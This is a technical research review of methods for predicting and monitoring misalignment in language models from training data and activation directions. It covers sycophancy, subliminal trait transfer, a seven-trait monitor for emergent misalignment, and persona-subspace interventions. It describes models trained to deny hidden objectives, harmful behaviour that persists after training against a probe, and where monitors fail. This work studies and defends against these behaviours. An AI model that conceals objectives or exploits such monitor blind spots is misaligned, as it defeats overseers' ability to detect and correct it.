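Suppose two hypothetical datasets each contain 10,000 answers, and each answer's projection difference is measured along a sycophancy direction. In the first, most answers flatter the user, and the average projection difference is 1.7. In the second, 200 answers (2%) have a projection difference of 6 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12.

Researchers could easily dismiss the second average. With 10,000 answers, it may well be statistically distinguishable from zero, but the average of a harmless dataset may be too if its writing style differs from the reference model's. A threshold loose enough to pass harmless datasets could also pass this one. Researchers therefore need a score for each sample, since sorting the scores would immediately reveal the 200 answers.

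Filtering experiments by Kowal and colleagues suggest that such small groups matter. Training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With the insecure code dataset, the model's evil score was near 1% after training on all the examples and about ten times as high after training on only the selected ones.

Scoring answers individually doesn't reveal a signal that is spread thinly across the data. If all 10,000 answers score 0.12, the average is the same as in the second dataset, but no answer stands out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this in the DPO stage of OLMo-3-7B. That stage made the model more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure (32% of the time, up from 12%), although the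 researchers found no overt example of this behaviour in the data.

The cause seems to be the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

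Blank, Ying and colleagues tried to filter out the preference pairs responsible for sycophancy, using a method from *Probe Based Data Attribution* by the interpretability company Goodfire. For each pair, they subtracted the activation on the rejected answer from the activation on the preferred one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change DPO had made to the model's activations. Removing the top 30,000 pairs had reduced a different harmful behaviour by 63% in Goodfire's experiment, but removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy in this one.

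The method uses a direction obtained after training, so its failure is not direct evidence against persona directions. The failure does suggest that developers should examine individual scores as well as the average. For preference data, they may also need a different baseline. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, so they should probably compare each preferred answer with the rejected one rather than with the model's own. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method for predicting which behaviours a preference dataset will amplify or suppress.

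### Three kinds of data that install hidden objectives

The model organisms described earlier learned their objectives from documents, from transcripts and from training to conceal. The tests of projection difference above used other data, so predictions of what it would show in each of these cases rest mostly on reasoning. How the data is generated may also matter. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that when researchers used a different procedure to regenerate the training data for one hidden behaviour, the resulting models were consistently harder to interpret.

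Documents that describe the behaviour have no user prompt, so researchers first have to decide what counts as the model's own answer. They could give the reference model the opening lines of each document and let it write the rest. The sycophancy direction came from answers that displayed the trait, but a report that an assistant flattered its testers need not be flattering. The expected score is therefore low, even though AuditBench showed that models can learn a behaviour from such reports.

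A high score would be ambiguous, because text about flattery may activate concepts whose directions overlap with the sycophancy direction. Researchers could check this by also scoring matching documents in which the testers found no flattery. If both sets scored equally high, the score would reflect the topic and would not help predict which behaviour the model will learn. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list training on synthetic documents among the methods they did not test.

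Trait change should be easiest to predict when the training transcripts display the behaviour and the behaviour matches a trait. AuditBench mixed its transcripts with an equal number of ordinary conversations, so for "Flattery" about half of the samples should score high, and the average should be about half that of the flattering transcripts alone. The nearest tested equivalent is the half-harmless datasets of Kowal and colleagues.

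Individual scores would be more useful than an average for "Contextual Optimism", because the behaviour appears only with certain users. The model that exploits reward-model biases is harder to detect, because most of its behaviour has little to do with sycophancy.

The projection difference may not detect dishonesty in transcripts that train a model to conceal its objective. Suppose a user asks whether the model has any undisclosed goals, and the training answer is a polite denial. A reference model with no hidden objective would truthfully give almost the same answer, so the projection difference would be close to zero, even though the denial is a lie when it comes from a model that has the objective.

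A better reference here is the checkpoint saved after the objective is installed but before concealment training, because its own answer would often be a confession. Even then, the score could have the wrong sign. A confession may discuss deceiving users at length and so have a larger projection onto a dishonesty direction than a bland denial does. The score would then be negative, wrongly predicting that concealment training will make the model more honest. Researchers could estimate the effect of wording alone by running the original model, which has no objective to hide, over the same confessions and denials.

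The closest evidence comes from the false-fact experiments, where answers that contradicted the model's beliefs scored higher on dishonesty. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that training a model to withhold information is a different setting, and they leave it to future work.

### When the text hides the trait

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt such as "You love cats", had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any visible reference to the trait. They then fine-tuned a "student", initially the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of these samples, and it developed the teacher's preference.

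The researchers compared the teacher's direction, which is the average change that the system prompt makes to the model's activations, with the student's direction, which is the average change that fine-tuning makes. The two became closely aligned during training, while students trained on neutral number sequences reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher's direction. Adding the student's direction to the original model reproduced much of the preference. When the researchers removed the teacher's direction from the teacher while it wrote the data, almost none of the preference transferred.

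So a trait can pass through unrelated text as a direction in activation space, which is promising for persona directions. The study found that gradients from the number sequences have a small, consistent component along the teacher's direction, but it did not compute projection differences on those sequences. Projection difference roughly approximates that component, and it is not known whether the approximation preserves such a weak signal. If it does, the signal should be easier to see in an average than in any single sample.

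Across 16 animals, the student tended to acquire a preference more strongly when the teacher's direction was better at steering the original model (rank correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect did not transfer. Steering can therefore help predict which traits could pass through unrelated data, but a developer would still need to check whether a particular dataset carries one of them.

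Another measurement from the study may be more useful for that purpose. Steering a model along a trait's direction usually raised the probability it assigned to number sequences that the same model had written with that trait. A developer could therefore steer the reference model along each direction of concern and check whether a suspect dataset becomes more probable. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues used the measurement to explain why subliminal learning rarely works between different models, but did not test it as a screening method. Steering raised the probability of another model's text much less reliably, so the check might miss data from an unrelated model. In their experiments, subliminal learning occurred when they trained low-rank adapters but not when they trained all the weights.

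Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a forecasting method that needs no trait direction. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations over the dataset, added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions, and observed which preferences changed. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

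| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast was close for two targets, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so a developer who did not know the actual change would probably make a worse forecast.

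In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram reads such data through probabilities instead of activations. The method places a description of an assistant before each question and asks how probable the base model finds the answer that follows. For two descriptions A and B, the score of an answer x is

Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A positive score favours A. One answer usually provides little evidence, so Amram adds up the scores of many answers. The method resembles the steering check above but uses a written description instead of a direction.

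Amram told OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity and should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, and Amram removed any answers that seemed suspicious. With 30 answers, the base model distinguished this data from the same model's ordinary answers with an AUC of 0.94. When asked directly which instructions lay behind the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that had written them scored 0.36. A Qwen base model reached 0.82, so the signal does not depend entirely on using a base model from the same family as the model that wrote the answers.

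The method needs a specific hypothesis. A description that mentioned only "a hidden intention" also picked out answers from a model openly told to love owls, so it was mostly detecting the presence of a system prompt. When the base model had to choose among six possible prompts from 30 answers, it was right 56% of the time, against 17% by chance. All of these intentions came from prompts, and an intention trained into a model may leave different traces.

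A positive result may also show only where the data came from, not that training on it will change behaviour. Amram fine-tuned student models on the filtered answers and tested them without a system prompt. The base model could still distinguish the secretly harmful model's students from the ordinary model's, with an AUC of 0.94, yet the harmful model's students behaved no more harmfully than the control students.

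## Tracking a model along directions fixed before training

A forecast from the training data can be wrong, so developers also need to measure what training does to the model. They can extract persona directions from the reference model, freeze them, and measure each new checkpoint along them. In the two main studies of this approach, frozen directions tracked misalignment closely and could also be used to cause or prevent it. Both studies examined overt misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers openly, and neither tested a model trained to conceal an objective.

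### Projection shift

The projection shift is the change in a model's average projection between two checkpoints on the same prompts. Let h₀ be the average activation before training, h₁ the average afterwards, and d₀ a direction of length 1 extracted before training. Then

projection shift = h₁ · d₀ − h₀ · d₀ = (h₁ − h₀) · d₀

Researchers could instead extract the direction again after training, call it d₁, and compare h₁ · d₁ with h₀ · d₀. Adding and subtracting h₁ · d₀ splits the result into two parts:

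h₁ · d₁ − h₀ · d₀ = (h₁ − h₀) · d₀ + h₁ · (d₁ − d₀)

The first term is the model's movement along the old direction, and it is the only term that a frozen direction measures. The second comes from the change in the direction itself.

The second term can easily be larger than the first. For example, if h₀ = (10, 2), h₁ = (10, 3), d₀ = (0, 1) and d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection rises from 2 to 8.4, but the model's own movement accounts for only 1 of the 6.4 points. The other 5.4 arise because d₁ gives weight to the first coordinate, which is large but did not change in training. Real activations also have large average components unrelated to any particular trait, so even a moderate change in direction can produce a large, misleading rise.

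Freezing the direction avoids this problem but can miss some changes in how the model represents the trait. If training moves the activations only at right angles to d₀, the projection shift is zero, even if the model now represents the trait along that other direction. Detecting such a rotation requires extracting the direction again from the fine-tuned model.

### Changed text or changed processing

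When each model writes its own responses, a projection shift reflects both changes in the text and changes in how the model processes it. Researchers can separate the two by running the fine-tuned model's text through the reference model.

Let y₀ be the reference model's response and y₁ the fine-tuned model's response to the same prompt. Write h₀(y) and h₁(y) for the average activations of the reference model and the fine-tuned model when they read a text y. The projection shift is then

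(h₁(y₁) − h₀(y₀)) · d₀ = (h₀(y₁) − h₀(y₀)) · d₀ + (h₁(y₁) − h₀(y₁)) · d₀

The first term compares the same model on two texts, so it measures the effect of changing the text. The second term compares two models on the same text, so any difference comes from a change in how the model processes it.

A small student project applied this check to reinforcement learning. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in which the user stated a wrong answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty based on another model's rating of how sycophantic the response was. After training, the sycophancy rating fell by 4.4 points out of 100, while the projection on a frozen sycophancy direction rose by 0.29, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. A second training run gave the same pattern.

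The original model's projection was 0.32 higher when it read the trained model's responses than when it read its own. Changes in how the model processed text therefore contributed only −0.03, which is within the noise. Training had changed what the model wrote, and the judge rated the new text less sycophantic even though it projected further along the sycophancy direction. Another run also penalised the projection, which fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's rating did not change significantly. A direction may therefore stop measuring a trait once developers train against it.

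With a concealed objective, the text term could be small because the model has learned to write innocent answers. Any remaining signal would have to be in the processing term, but that term is rarely zero after narrow training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that such training shifts activations even on unrelated text. Part of the processing term may therefore be an offset unrelated to the trait, and researchers need a comparable harmless training run to judge how large that offset is.

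### A monitor built from seven traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses a model's projection shifts to estimate how misaligned it has become. They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions to show it and five to do the opposite, combined each instruction with 30 questions, and took the difference of means.

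They read every activation at the last token of the prompt. At each checkpoint they averaged the activations over the same 115 prompts, which covered technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics and included some that pressed the model to agree. Since the text was the same at every checkpoint, the shifts could come only from changes in how the model processed it.

The team fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each run trained a low-rank adapter on 1,000 examples, with a measurement every 10 steps. The researchers measured each checkpoint's misalignment by asking it 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o judge the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the answers that could be scored were misaligned, which means at least five answers when all 72 could be scored.

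For each model, they then fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven shifts. They calibrated it on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests. They tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with evil associations. The number sequences did not make these models dangerous, so that dataset served as a harmless case.

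The test covered 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous ones and raised five false alarms. The table compares the monitor with other measurements, including an "evil" direction built with the method of Chen and colleagues.

| Measurement | Fitting method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
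| Seven trait directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Evil direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Evil direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Size of the activation change, in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Nghiem and colleagues compare their monitor with the linear version of the evil direction, which had done best on the calibration data. With a linear fit, the seven directions together ranked checkpoints no better than the evil direction alone. The monitor's advantage came from combining several traits through a method that can fit curves and thresholds.

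The choice of traits also mattered. A random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for traits such as formality, humour and warmth, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. A monitor that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same number of errors as one that used all seven safety traits, and one that used honesty alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. Sycophancy was among the three least useful traits in every model.

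These results do not show that the monitor detects a loss of honesty specifically. The seven directions overlap, and Nghiem and colleagues say they should be read together, not as separate tests of each trait. A single axis, corresponding mainly to less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation in the shifts across the calibration runs. In Llama and Gemma, even fine-tuning on school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though less far.

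Distance along this axis is not enough to identify a dangerous model. Two Llama runs ended at almost the same point on it, but the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. The full set of seven shifts differed between the two runs.

### Harmless training also moves the model

To test whether the monitor responds to harmful content or just to fine-tuning, the researchers used a dataset of answers that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each of the same prompts. The researchers then trained each model three times on 1,000 reckless answers and three times on the 1,000 matching safe ones.

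Training on reckless answers produced misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model. Training on safe answers produced rates of at most 0.5%, but the total shift was still 72% as large as with reckless answers in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. An auditor who looked only at the size of the shift could easily have raised a false alarm about the models trained on safe answers.

The monitor handled this case fairly well. Across the experiment, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. All the missed checkpoints in the experiment had misalignment rates only slightly above the 6% threshold.

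The monitor gives little advance warning. In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The monitor is useful mainly because it takes little compute, since once calibrated it needs no generated answers and no judge.

### Limits of the calibration

The monitor learns what dangerous shifts look like from examples, and it needs good ones to be highly accurate. When the researchers left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and then tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. This suggests that the main result depends heavily on the similarity between the medical advice and the harmful advice in the test sets.

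A broader set of calibration examples can make up for the lack of a close match. When the team added the extreme-sports and number-sequence runs to the calibration data and removed all the harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints on the advice datasets. Also removing extreme sports raised the miss rate to 68%, because three of the models then had almost no dangerous examples. For an unknown hidden objective, a developer may have no labelled examples.

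The calibration also depends on the wording of the prompts used to extract the directions. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased those prompts, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the originals. The monitor still ranked checkpoints almost as well, with an AUC of 0.984, but at the original threshold it missed 8.8% of the dangerous ones instead of 1.8%.

The monitor's performance fell further under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The monitor calibrated on low-rank adapters missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, although it raised almost no false alarms and its AUC was still 0.93. On the harmful datasets, the two kinds of training moved the models in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.91. But the shift levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with about 60 for adapters, so the same distance no longer indicated the same amount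 of misalignment. Lowering the threshold reduced the misses to 8.9%, but choosing the new threshold required the true labels.

Transfer to new models was unreliable. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but missed all of them in Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating on Qwen 2.5 14B reduced the miss rate for that model to 16.4%.

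The most serious failure for auditors was that the monitor never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. Recalibration did not restore comparable accuracy. One likely reason is that projection shift measures change from a starting point, so it does not detect misalignment already present there.

Nghiem and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and they exclude deliberately hidden backdoors and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. An average over their 115 prompts could also miss an objective that appears only under narrow conditions, such as AuditBench's "Contextual Optimism".

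### Drift that tests of behaviour missed

In a later study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) shows that frozen directions can detect a change that does not appear in the model's answers. Kaplan applied the same monitoring code to Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan trained both on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers. The internal readings moved steadily as that share grew.

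With reasoning switched on, Qwen's behaviour hardly changed. One set of questions tested whether it would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. A model trained on 75% harmful advice turned these down about as often as one trained only on correct advice (1.2 percentage points less, which is within the noise). With reasoning switched off, the same model turned them down 30 percentage points less often. A developer who tested only the normal configuration, with reasoning on, would have missed the change.

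Kaplan measured the projections with reasoning off, the condition in which the behaviour was also visible. The measurements don't show what the projections would have been while the model was reasoning its way to a good answer. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it was not hiding bad intentions. The result is closer to concealment than anything in the original study, but the reasoning seems to have overridden the effects of training rather than disguised them.

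### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

For monitoring, projections only need to correlate with behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether directions fixed before training also cause the behaviour. The experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and a subspace, here a small set of directions treated as one object.

To extract the subspace, Nadaf first had the model answer questions under a neutral instruction. The model then read each answer twice, once after an instruction describing a writer of dangerously reckless advice and once after one describing a careful and helpful writer. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the instruction described the writer.

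Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style. For the main experiments, Nadaf saved up to four directions at each of three layers before any fine-tuning.

Removing the subspace means replacing each activation h at those layers with

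h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the saved directions, with length 1 and at right angles to each other. The product QQᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace. Nadaf removed it throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then switched the removal off and tested the model normally. In a separate experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model while it answered. In a third, Nadaf added the main direction at each layer to the original model, which had no harmful training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

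| Intervention | No intervention | Persona subspace | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal throughout fine-tuning | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Removal after fine-tuning, while the model answers | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
| Injection into the original model | 0.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |

The injection result is for a push equal to 30% of the normal activation size, the largest at which the answers stayed coherent. With a 20% push, 5.6% of answers were misaligned, and with a 25% push, 19.8% were. At the largest push, the original model was more misaligned than the one trained on harmful advice.

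The second row is the most relevant to the stability of a frozen direction. Removing the subspace after training reduced misalignment by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). The old directions still had a causal effect in the fine-tuned model, but most of the misalignment remained. Training may have created other routes to the same behaviour, or removing the subspace after training may be a weaker intervention. Nadaf could not distinguish between these explanations.

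Intervening on the weights was much less effective than intervening on the activations. When Nadaf stopped the weight updates from writing along the subspace, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights after training also failed. In one, the edited model became misaligned again at the same injected dose as the unedited model. A direction that can be used to read and steer a trait therefore may not show where training stored it.

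### What removal took away

The fall from 27.7% to 0.0% is large, but the model also stopped giving the reckless financial advice it had been trained to give. The measure of this narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, far more than the maximum loss of 5 percentage points that Nadaf had set in advance. This measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers better aligned will automatically lower it. The experiment cannot show whether removal prevented misalignment in particular or left the model unable to represent a bad character at all.

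The control is also weaker than it looks. The random directions matched the persona subspace in number and layer, but the model's activations lie much less along them, so removing them disturbs the model less. Nadaf did not test a control that removed an equally large part of the activations. The persona subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual Assistant character, but this overlap does not account for the result, because misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace at right angles to that direction.

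All the results come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, so the subspace existed before the harmful training but may not come from pretraining.

### A forecast from the first training step

Nadaf also asked whether the very first update already pushes a model towards broad misalignment. Each test question had one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length. The margin was the difference between their log-probabilities:

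M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

Nadaf computed the first update that training would make, u, and took its dot product with the gradient of the margin, ∇M. A positive ∇M · u means that this update makes the misaligned answer relatively more probable.

For 69% of the groups of related questions, the first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The difference was small, about 7% of the effect common to both. The first-step values also correlated with how far each group's margin had moved by later steps, at 0.77 to 0.80 from step 20 to step 375.

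This forecast is less useful for screening than the correlation suggests. It mainly predicts which questions will shift, and it does so for harmless training too. The first step on ordinary helpful conversations raised the margin more than the first step on insecure code did. A judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of free answers as misaligned for the models trained on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version, the reverse of the expected order. The calculation also doesn't use the persona subspace, so it doesn't show that a first reading along frozen directions would predict the outcome.

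### Dependence on the training method

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide a partial check on both studies. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and measured how closely its average activation change matched a direction separating misaligned from aligned answers. The cosine was +0.17 with a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 with full fine-tuning on the same data. Misaligned answers were also more common after low-rank training (3.4%) than after full fine-tuning (0.3%).

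This seems to conflict with the finding by Nghiem and colleagues that both methods move a model the same way. The data probably explain the difference. Nghiem and colleagues compared the methods using openly harmful advice, whereas insecure code contains no statement of harmful intent. Drake and Eberstadt also found that bad medical advice makes models broadly misaligned under full fine-tuning.

They confirmed that the direction has a causal role by removing it from a misaligned model, which roughly halved the misalignment, from 21% to 10%. But when they steered a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions at the same strength caused no such rise. Nadaf's removal had the opposite effect, possibly because the model can't compensate for removal in the same way. Removal sets the component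 along the direction to zero whatever the model does. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, so the model can learn to offset it by producing more of the direction, and the surplus remains when the steering stops. If so, the projection could look normal throughout training when measured with steering on, and developers would see the surplus only with steering off.

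## Comparing the direction before and after training

Researchers check whether fine-tuning has rotated a direction by extracting it again from the fine-tuned model and measuring the angle between the old and new versions. The angle alone is a poor guide to whether a frozen direction, meaning the old version reused without updating, is still accurate. In one group of models, rotations of up to 35 degrees barely changed a frozen direction's accuracy, while in other models fairly light fine-tuning made many frozen directions unreliable.

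### Measuring the angle

The extractions before and after training should use the same instructions, questions, filter, layer and reading position. A cosine of 0.72 between the frozen and the re-extracted direction, for example, corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees. Whether that is a large change depends on the cosine between two unrelated directions and the cosine between two extractions from an unchanged model.

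The cosine between random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so at a width of 4,096 even a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations above chance. Almost any re-extracted direction will pass a test against chance. A stricter test also compares the frozen direction with the fine-tuned model's direction for another trait. If the frozen sycophancy direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the fine-tuned model's humour direction, a cosine of 0.72 with its sycophancy direction would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had preserved anything specific to sycophancy.

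The upper limit comes from noise. Each extraction gives the underlying direction plus an error that depends on which answers the model happened to write. In a space with thousands of dimensions, errors from separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the direction itself. They make each estimate longer but add almost nothing to the dot product, so the cosine falls. Let r₀ be the cosine between two independent extractions from the reference model, and r₁ the same figure for the fine-tuned model. Then

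observed cosine ≈ cos θ · √(r₀ r₁)

where θ is the angle between the underlying directions. If both reliabilities are 0.90, an observed cosine of 0.72 corrects to 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, or 37 degrees. Sampling noise was responsible for 7 of the original 44 degrees.

Researchers can easily overcorrect. Suppose they measure reliability by splitting their data in half, but compute the main cosine from all of it. If the split-half reliability is r, the full dataset has a higher reliability of 2r / (1 + r). A reliability of 0.90 therefore becomes 0.95, and the corrected cosine falls to 0.76. Researchers also overcorrect if the repeated extractions use new questions but the two models answered the same ones. Differences between the question sets lower the reliability but not the observed cosine. Sampling new answers to the same questions avoids this.

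The correction matters most when the fine-tuned model rarely shows the trait and few of its answers pass the filter. If r₁ is 0.30 and r₀ is 0.90, an observed cosine of 0.40 looks like a rotation of 66 degrees, but the corrected cosine is 0.77, or 40 degrees. The corrected cosine is also sensitive to errors in r₁. If the true value of r₁ were 0.25, the corrected cosine would be 0.84.

### The choice of coordinates

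The angle also depends on how researchers scale the activations. A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate the cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the direction separating unsafe from safe requests in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the corresponding direction in a model fine-tuned from it. The raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. After Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosine settled at about 0.82.

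Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so that activations vary equally in every direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 and found a cosine of about 0.80 (37 degrees) before whitening and 0.31 (72 degrees) after it. They conclude that the two models share part of the direction, but a smaller part than the raw cosine suggests.

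A rule such as "a direction is stable if its cosine exceeds 0.8" therefore has no fixed meaning. Researchers need to choose one set of coordinates in advance and use it for the trait, the repeated extractions and the unrelated directions.

### Rotation, offset and lost information

Suppose fine-tuning changes every activation in roughly the same way:

h → A h + b

The matrix A can rotate or stretch the space, and b is an offset. If v₀ is the difference between the class averages before training, the difference afterwards is v₁ = A v₀. The offset cancels, so re-extracting the direction can show only how A changed it.

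How well the frozen direction separates responses that show the trait from responses that lack it depends on

s = ‖v₁‖ cos θ / σ

where ‖v₁‖ is the new distance between the two class averages, θ is the angle of rotation and σ is the standard deviation of the projections within each class. A rotation lowers cos θ. Training can also make ‖v₁‖ small compared with the spread of the activations, so that the fine-tuned model hardly distinguishes the two classes. If no other direction separates them either, the model has lost the information, at least in a form that a linear method can read.

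A worked example shows how differently these changes behave. In it, the projections in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are s = 3.0 apart. The AUC is Φ(s/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An alarm with its threshold halfway between the averages catches 93% of the responses that show the trait (its recall) and wrongly flags 7% of the others.

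A rotation of 30 degrees cuts the separation from 3.0 to 2.6 and the AUC to 0.967. An offset of −2 along the direction leaves the AUC at 0.983 because it lowers every projection by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. But the average projection for responses that show the trait falls to 1.0, below the threshold of 1.5, and recall drops to 31%. The table also includes a larger rotation and a loss of information that shrinks the separation from 3.0 to 1.0. For rotation and information loss, the midpoint between the classes is assumed to stay the same.

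| Change | Cosine | AUC of frozen direction | AUC of re-extracted direction | Recall at old threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 93% | 7% |
| Rotation of 30° | 0.87 | 0.967 | 0.983 | 90% | 10% |
| Rotation of 60° | 0.50 | 0.856 | 0.983 | 77% | 23% |
| Offset of −2 | 1.00 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 31% | under 0.1% |
| Separation shrinks to 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 69% | 31% |

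The offset harms the alarm most, but it changes neither the cosine nor the AUC. An offset of +2 would be just as harmful in the other direction, raising the false alarm rate to 69%. Resetting the threshold corrects an offset, and re-extracting the direction corrects a rotation, but neither helps if the information has been lost.

Training a model against a fixed detector can produce something close to an offset. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), activations moved across the detector's boundary, but the harmful behaviour continued and newly trained detectors could still recognise it.

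### Directions that worked despite rotating

Most evidence on frozen directions comes from linear probes for properties other than character traits. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation h as w · h + c, with learned weights w and a learned constant c. Only the component of h along w affects the score, so a probe works like a persona direction with a built-in threshold.

Tsatsos trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two models fine-tuned from the same base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process and killing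 a person. Tsatsos always tested probes on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data.

Distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe requests by 30 to 35 degrees, and chat training rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. The frozen probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. After training, their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

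Sampling noise does not explain the rotation. When Tsatsos corrected for it by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half, the cosines changed by no more than 0.03. In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the angle would imply if the activations formed equal, round clouds. This may be because part of the rotation went into directions perpendicular to the probe's weights. In the chat models, the share was sometimes above the prediction and sometimes below it.

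Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or which of two arbitrary groups it belongs to. Distillation rotated most of these by nearly the same amount as the safety direction. In three of the four model families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all the arbitrary groupings, and in the fourth it rotated less. These differences were only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 35 degrees was therefore typical of this training. Without such controls, an auditor might have concluded that distillation had specifically altered how the model represents harm.

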